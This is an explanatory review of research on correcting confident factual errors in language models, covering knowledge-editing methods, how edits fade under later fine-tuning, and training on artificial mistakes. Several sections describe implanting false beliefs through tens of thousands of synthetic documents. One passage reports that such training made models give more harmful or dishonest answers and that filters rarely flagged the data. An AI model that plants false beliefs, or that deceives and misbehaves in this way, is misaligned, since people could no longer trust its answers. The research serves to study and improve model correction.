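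Rewording the prompt is the easier test of a correction. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef et al., 2025) reports that one set of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits succeeded on 100% of the original prompts and 96% of paraphrases. Success only required the new answer to be more probable than the old one.

Negation is a harder test of an edit. If an edit makes English a woman's mother tongue, the model should not complete "her mother tongue is not" with "English". *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edits this way and concluded that most of their apparent success is illusory, because the edits mainly create a shortcut from the subject to the new word.

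The effect of a correction also depends on where the fact sits among other facts. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) arranged facts in hierarchies, from general principles at the root to specific details at the leaves, and edited them with a method called MEND. With 1,000 training items in biology, accuracy was 38.9% for root facts and 46.2% for leaf facts. With 10,000 items, it fell to 20.3% and 40.5%. Changes spread more strongly from root to leaves than from leaves to root. Velmark's river is a leaf fact, so correcting it should be relatively easy but teach the model little else.

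In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of implied facts. They taught 24 false facts to Llama-3.3-70B, one at a time, by three methods: a persuasive prompt, AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The synthetic documents included news articles, textbooks and academic papers that treated the false fact as true and described its consequences.

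One false fact taught to the model was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested it by asking the model to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed such tests. Models trained on synthetic documents usually passed them, and also kept the new belief when they had to criticize it or debate it with another model. Training on paraphrases of a single description generalized less well than training on varied documents.

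The results depended on how plausible each fact was beforehand. In a separate test, the researchers used synthetic documents to implant 20 false facts in Llama-3.1-8B, then trained new probes to distinguish the implanted facts from true ones.

| Type of false fact | Example | Facts that the probe could not tell from true ones |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | All |
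| Event before it ends | A golfer rejected a move to a rival league | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | None |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | None |

A probe can pick up differences that have nothing to do with belief, such as unusual wording in the synthetic documents. But the models' behaviour followed a similar pattern to the probe results. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text. A confident error about an obscure person or place is more like the golfer example than the gravity one, because few other facts depend on it. Training on varied documents should therefore correct many such errors, though producing 40,000 documents per fact is expensive.

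### Does the correction damage other knowledge?

A larger gradient does not make a correction more precise, as the formula for spillover shows. Suppose that one small training step raises the right answer's score by 0.30 on a paraphrase and shifts a score on an unrelated question by 0.03. A gradient twice as large in the same direction would change the scores by 0.60 and 0.06. The ratio would still be ten to one, because it depends on which weights the questions share.

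Clemente and colleagues found that contradicting facts a model had learned damaged its other knowledge much more than teaching it new facts did. They trained a small GPT-2 model on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 new ones, after which it still answered about 93% of the original 2,000 correctly. When further training contradicted some of the later facts, accuracy on the original 2,000 fell below 60%, even with only 10 to 100 contradictions. Restricting the changes to rarely used weights had protected old facts from new ones, but it did not prevent this drop.

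These figures probably overstate the risk for current models. The 2,000 facts came from recent fine-tuning, so they may have been easier to overwrite than facts that appeared many times in pre-training. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues saw no clear loss of knowledge when they changed a single fact in a 27-billion-parameter model. Clemente and colleagues also showed that developers can identify risky updates in advance. A simple classifier used the model's activations and gradients to sort facts into familiar, new and contradictory with about 95% accuracy.

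*Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence* (2026) reports that 1,000 successive AlphaEdit edits reduced Qwen2.5-7B to chance on MMLU, even though the method has a constraint meant to protect unrelated knowledge. It also found that editing changed how much models relied on a supplied document rather than their own memory for unedited facts. Tests that measure only accuracy can miss this effect.

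A correction can also change a model's general behaviour. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues asked their fine-tuned models questions unrelated to the event they had been trained on and counted misaligned answers, such as harmful or dishonest ones. Models that retained the old fact more strongly gave misaligned answers more often. The correlation across facts was 0.77 on one set of questions and 0.96 on another, though the 0.96 apparently excludes a fact about Pluto that did not fit the pattern.

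One version of the training text came from a model told to assert the false fact and never admit it was false. The other described a world in which the fact was true, along with its consequences. The second version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and in most cases the probe scored the new fact as more true than the old one. Filters for harmful content flagged at most 2.2% of any of these datasets, so a developer would have to look for the problem after training.

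All the harmful updates in this experiment were false, so it is unclear whether training a model to name Velmark's true river, while its hidden states still favour the wrong one, would have a similar effect. Either way, training on an explanation of the fact and its consequences seems safer than training on the new answer alone. Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning instead reduces forgetting by weakening the correction.

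### Does it survive later training?

Edited facts are fragile even when the model assigns them a probability close to 1. Wen and Zhang fine-tuned their edited models on unrelated text, after removing passages that shared key words with the edited facts. In one example, they had edited GPT-2 XL to output Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5.

| Stage | Most probable answer | Second |
|---|---|---|
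| Before editing | Microsoft, 0.258 | Nokia, 0.201 |
| After editing | Apple, 0.992 | Nokia, 0.004 |
| After 0.4 passes through the new text | Apple, 0.297 | Intel, 0.179 |
| After 0.8 passes | Intel, 0.183 | Apple, 0.126 |
| After 2 passes | Intel, 0.247 | Nokia, 0.147 |

Facts from pre-training lasted longer, although their average probability was only about 60%. The model still gave about 80% of them after fine-tuning, and most editing methods did worse after at least some kinds of later training. A correction may therefore not last even if the model is highly confident in it at first. Wen and Zhang suggest that facts from pre-training are durable because they appear in many different sentences, whereas an edit usually involves one wording and a few layers.

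Cheng and colleagues tested 254 combinations of model, editing method and later training. The next table shows the success rate of 1,000 edits before and after fine-tuning on common-sense questions. LoRA fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed.

| Model | Editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
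|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

No one kind of fine-tuning was always the most destructive. Full fine-tuning barely affected the edits in GPT-J but removed most of them in Llama-2. Fine-tuning may also weaken edits more on reworded prompts than on the original ones. In the set of 1,000 edits mentioned earlier, success after fine-tuning fell to 91% on the original prompts and 77% on paraphrases. The paper attributes this set to Llama-2, but its main results list the same success rates on the original prompts for GPT2-XL, so the Llama-2 label may be wrong.

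People who forget a correction often go back to their original confident error, but edited models that lose a correction often give a third answer. Wen and Zhang's models seldom returned to the original word and usually produced another of the same kind, like Intel in the example. One of Cheng and colleagues' models originally placed a man's employer in Paris, then gave Philadelphia after the edit and London after fine-tuning. Edits to common words such as "English" tended to last, while edits to rare names were lost more easily. Checking only whether the old error has returned would miss many lost corrections.

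Results conflict on whether freezing the edited layers during later fine-tuning preserves the edits. When Wen and Zhang fine-tuned only the last eight of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, edits made in an early layer lasted as well as facts from pre-training. But Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the unedited layers removed more edits than fine-tuning all layers. A simpler safeguard is to repeat the test questions after every later round of training and include the corrections in the new training data.

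These durability results mostly concern edits, which change few weights. Slocum and colleagues challenged their models with arguments and longer reasoning, but their main tests did not include later fine-tuning on other material. Training on their varied documents resembles pre-training more closely than editing does, so the corrections might last longer, but this needs testing.

### Do models show hypercorrection?

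No known experiment varies a model's confidence in an error while holding the difficulty of the fact fixed, so it is unclear whether confidence itself makes errors easier or harder to correct.

The most closely related results suggest that models do not hypercorrect. Clemente and colleagues' models took longer to learn contradictions, but the study treated conflict as either present or absent. Slocum and colleagues found that the least plausible facts were the hardest to implant, but they graded plausibility by rules of thumb, and a false law of gravity conflicts with far more of a model's knowledge than a false story about a golfer does. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did measure prior belief, but the answers that conflicted with it most were also the strangest, such as an Eiffel Tower floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

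One older result looks more like hypercorrection. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) inserted numerical errors into the reasoning of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3, and all three recovered from large errors more often than from small ones. But a large error is easier to notice in a calculation, however confident the model is. The models also recovered within a single answer, without any change to their weights.

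A single training step gives no reason to expect hypercorrection, because the correct answer starts further behind when the model is confident in a wrong one. If the correct river, the Orla, and 99 wrong rivers each have a probability of 0.01, any increase in the Orla's score puts it ahead. If one wrong river, the Tesna, has the other 0.99 instead, training on the correct label raises the Orla's score by the same amount, but the Orla starts 4.6 points behind.

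A proper test would match confident and unsure errors on how well known the subject is, how common the right answer is as a word, and how much probability the model assigns to that answer. Both groups would get the same labels and the same number of training steps. Researchers would then test the model on paraphrases, implied facts and unrelated questions, and repeat the tests after further training.

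### Persuading a model within a conversation

A correction typed into a chat can seem to work temporarily, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, a persuasive prompt made the model act on a false fact in many tasks, but the model often abandoned the fact when another model argued against it.

Researchers can train a model to accept what its prompt asserts, but this may teach the model to follow the prompt rather than believe it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), training on 1,000 or 4,000 false facts raised Qwen3.6-27B's belief rate to about 0.9, but the rate at which it accepted a fact without citing the prompt stayed at or below 0.2. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found that models' accuracy was close to chance, about 50%, when a premise contradicted what they had learned,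 and that fine-tuning helped only slightly. When the premise only added information, fine-tuning raised accuracy to about 90%.

Unstable knowledge is easier to override. *LMEnt* (2025) checked a model's answers at six points during training and counted how often each switched between right and wrong. The more often an answer had switched, the more easily a prompt could change it in the finished model. The study left out answers that never switched, which would include the most stable errors. It also does not show that answers that switched more often would be easier to change by updating the model's weights.

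### Training on artificial mistakes

A different approach is to teach a model to notice its own mistakes, so that nobody has to correct each one separately. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried this with three models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. They prepared the training data as follows:

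1. A program wrote correct step-by-step solutions and left 80% of them unchanged.
2. In the other 20%, it replaced between one and four steps with wrong ones, such as an addition with a missed carry.
3. After each wrong step, it inserted "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step.
4. Training ignored the wrong step itself, so the model learned to recognize and correct the mistake but not to make it.

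The method raised multiplication accuracy by less than 5 percentage points compared with training on correct solutions alone. On Sudoku, two models gained roughly 10 points and the third gained nothing. To find out why, Wu and colleagues cut off solutions just after a mistake and let the trained models continue. Some of the mistakes were artificial, and others came from versions of the same models trained only on correct solutions.

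| Model and task | Recognition of artificial mistakes | Recognition of natural mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

The artificial mistakes were not obviously unrealistic. For multiplication, 10,000 artificial versions of a step included the exact natural mistake in more than 95% of cases. But the program inserted mistakes at random places, whereas a model makes its own mistakes where the preceding text makes them likely. In those places, the model is also likely to accept the wrong step when it checks.

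Recognizing a mistake did not ensure a correction either. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 recognized 78% of natural mistakes but corrected only 40%. Wu and colleagues say in their discussion that when a model recognized a mistake without correcting it, it almost always repeated the same wrong step. That is hard to reconcile with their results section, which reports repetition in only 25% of Qwen2.5's failures, although the model had recognized the mistake in nearly two thirds of them. Sampling at a higher temperature hardly changed the correction rates, so the repeated errors were probably not just an effect of greedy decoding.

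This means that a list of plausible mistakes is a poor substitute for correction data made from the model's own mistakes, in the contexts where it makes them. The context matters especially for confident errors, because it makes the wrong answer so probable. However, Wu and colleagues did not train a model on its own mistakes for comparison. They infer the advantage of using those mistakes from the success of reinforcement learning, which uses the model's own output, and they tested only small models on simple tasks.

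### Supplied answers or the model's own mistakes?

Training on text that answers the question about Velmark with "the Orla" directly raises the probability of the right answer. Training on text that contains "the Tesna", an admission of error and then "the Orla" teaches the model to revise its answer. If the model is also trained to produce the words "the Tesna", this strengthens the error. Wu and colleagues' method avoids this by ignoring those words during training, but nothing then directly makes that first answer less likely.

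Models seem to have some unused ability to revise. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often missed errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when someone else presented them. On one set of mathematics problems, they used words that signal a correction about 180% more often for someone else's errors than for their own.

Fine-tuning can bring out part of this ability. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained models to retract wrong answers to factual questions. On questions of the same kind, Qwen2.5-7B retracted 11% of its wrong answers before training and 79% afterwards. The share of its retracted answers that were wrong fell from 88% to 84%. When the researchers shifted the trained model's hidden states towards belief in its answer, it retracted only 20% of its errors. Retraction therefore still depended on internal signs of doubt, which may be weakest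 for confident errors. A retraction also warns the user but doesn't supply the correct answer.

For short factual errors, the model's own mistakes are probably most useful for identifying which questions need labels. The training text can then give the right answer in varied wordings, with an explanation and some of its implications. For long solutions, the model's own faulty steps are more useful as training material, because a correct solution written by someone else may never reach the point where the model goes wrong. Those steps have to come from the current model, since each round of training can change its errors.
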